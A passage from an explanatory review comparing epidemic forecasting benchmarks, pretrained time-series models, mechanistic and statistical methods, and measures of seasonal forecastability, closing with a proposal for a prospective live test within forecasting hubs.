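| Data | 11 datasets, mostly daily COVID-19 data | 40 datasets, 8 diseases | 10,799 outbreaks, 13 diseases |
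| Methods | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Last-value forecast | No method beat it more than half the time | Worst median error | Not included |
| Best methods | Last value, on most datasets | Pretrained TimesFM and Chronos-2 | Simple feed-forward networks |

Lyu and colleagues built SpatialEpiBench to test methods that use data from neighboring regions, where an outbreak may give early warning. Most of these methods did worse than the last-value forecast at horizons from a day to a month. They did worse even during outbreaks, when assuming no change should fail, because they strongly underpredicted growth. Building epidemic equations or calendar effects into the methods helped in some cases, but adding one such feature at random made forecasts worse more often than it improved them.

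Lyu and colleagues had an AI system try more than 250 ways of using the map of neighboring regions to see whether better design would help. The resulting model beat the last-value forecast on six of the 11 datasets, but none of the improvement came from the map. Travel links might work better, since two distant cities with frequent flights can exchange more infections than two neighboring states.

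Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, found the reverse, with the last-value forecast in last place. Pretrained models, which SpatialEpiBench did not include, cannot fully explain the difference. DLinear, a simple linear method tested in both benchmarks, lost to the last-value forecast in SpatialEpiBench but beat it in EpiCastBench. Differences in the test procedures probably contributed. Lyu and colleagues retrained every method on only the latest 100 observations, which is just over three months of daily data and may not include an earlier wave. Panja and colleagues let methods learn from much longer histories. They also describe using a fixed starting point for the forecasts. If that fell on a Sunday, when many places report few cases, the last value would be a poor guide to the following month.

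EpiCastBench's results are encouraging for pretraining because TimesFM and Chronos-2 had an advantage even though they learned from general collections of time series, not from epidemics in particular. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues also report accurate short-term forecasts from such models. But Dudley and colleagues found that an earlier version of Chronos was not competitive with Mantis, and CAPE had lower errors than Chronos-2. Many of EpiCastBench's datasets had also been public for years, so the pretrained models may have been trained on some of the values they were tested on. Their advantage was least consistent on short series with many zeros, the kind of data forecasters have at the start of an outbreak.

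In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) divided long records into separate outbreaks to imitate the arrival of a new disease. Simple feed-forward networks were the most robust overall, but statistical methods such as ARIMA did slightly better before the peak, when forecasts are most useful. About three quarters of the outbreaks come from historical US records of diseases such as polio, measles and smallpox, so the averages are less informative about modern surveillance. Adiga and colleagues also used the whole curve to locate each outbreak and kept only those lasting 8 to 52 weeks, but a forecaster early in a real outbreak does not know its full curve or how long it will last.

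### Some seasons are harder to forecast

A model can do worse this year than last year without having become a worse model. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, measured how much regular structure a series contains, whatever model someone applies to it. Their method breaks the series into waves of different frequencies and calculates the entropy, H, of how the variation is spread among them:

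forecastability = 1 − H / log(2π)

Pure noise spreads its variation evenly over all frequencies and scores 0%. A single smooth wave scores 100%.

Flu admissions in California scored 19.5% for forecastability in 2021–22 and 41.6% in 2017–18. Seasons with higher peaks were generally more forecastable, perhaps because random variation matters less when there are more cases. The two seasons around the 2009 pandemic, when a good forecast would have been especially valuable, scored lower than their size would suggest.

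White and León then compared the scores with the results of the COVID-19 and flu hubs. AMJ's *Which Disease Seasons Are Hardest to Forecast?* reports that the ensembles' relative error was about 0.5% to 0.9% lower for each extra percentage point of forecastability. If that held across the whole range of California's flu seasons, the error would be roughly 10% to 17% lower in the most forecastable season than in the least. That difference is enough to change a ranking of models tested in different years, but other factors would account for most of the error. The pattern did not hold for flu in 2022–23, the first large season after the pandemic.

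The score is more useful for judging past forecasts than for planning. Analysts can calculate a season's score only after the season ends, and it depends heavily on whether the data are daily or weekly and how much they have been smoothed.

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, measured predictability by how often the same short sequences of rises and falls recur. They found that single outbreaks are often predictable, but that series spanning many years are less so, partly because the process behind them changes. This favors models that adapt quickly over models that fit one set of rules to decades of data.

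### What each approach has in its favor

Mechanistic models, which use equations for how infections spread, can estimate what would happen if schools closed, which is impossible from past case counts alone. They can also forecast well. UMass-MechBayes, a mechanistic model, was the best single model for COVID-19 deaths in the Mantis comparison, with an error only one point higher than the Hub ensemble's. But the equations alone don't guarantee accurate forecasts. In the CAPE study, a basic SIR model fitted to each series had an average squared error of 0.427, nearly twice ARIMA's.

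Statistical methods need little computing power, are easy to refit every week and are hard to beat by much, but they can predict little about a wave that has not yet appeared in the data. Pretrained models have done best in several retrospective tests and need no history of the new disease, which makes them attractive to small health departments. However, they have not yet been shown to anticipate turning points in live use. Mantis accurately forecast the size of one dengue surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas but placed it 18 weeks too early, which could have led a hospital to prepare and then stand down before the surge came.

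The approaches also overlap, because Mantis and CAPE learn mostly from mechanistic simulations. If their simulators leave out something important, such as people's growing reluctance to follow rules, the networks may miss it too.

### A live test

Retrospective tests cannot settle whether epidemic forecasts hold up as conditions change, because developers know what happened and usually have cleaner data than forecasters had at the time. A fair test would run inside the existing forecasting hubs for several seasons. Developers would deposit their models in advance with an independent group, which would run every model each week on the data available that day. The group would later score the forecasts against the counts as revised by a date everyone had agreed on beforehand.

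The comparison would include each pretrained model twice, once unchanged and once with weekly updates. If the unchanged version did well on a new disease, that would be evidence of transfer. If only the updated version did well, its success would be due largely to the updating, as ARGO's was. The comparison should also include the last-value forecast, ARIMA, a mechanistic model and the ensemble, all refitted weekly. It should test prediction intervals that adjust after each miss as well, because they might correct poor coverage without a better model.

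The organizers of a forecasting test would need to report results separately for growth, peaks and declines. They would also need to avoid treating every result as independent evidence. Forecasts for 50 states, over 30 weeks and at four horizons, produce 6,000 results, but if one national wave hits all the states within a month, the test covers closer to one turning point than 6,000. Testing forecasts for several diseases in several countries would provide more turning points than dividing one country into smaller areas.

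Dudley and Eisenberg would also measure how much the ensemble improves when a model joins it. A pretrained model that is no more accurate than the others could still be valuable if it makes different mistakes. With the 28 models in the earlier example, lowering the average correlation between their errors from 0.6 to 0.4 would cut the ensemble's error by about 17%, even if no individual model improved.

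The most important case is a new pathogen, and nobody can know in advance when one will appear. The deposited models would have to stay ready to run from the first weeks of reports, before their developers could adjust them to fit the outbreak.
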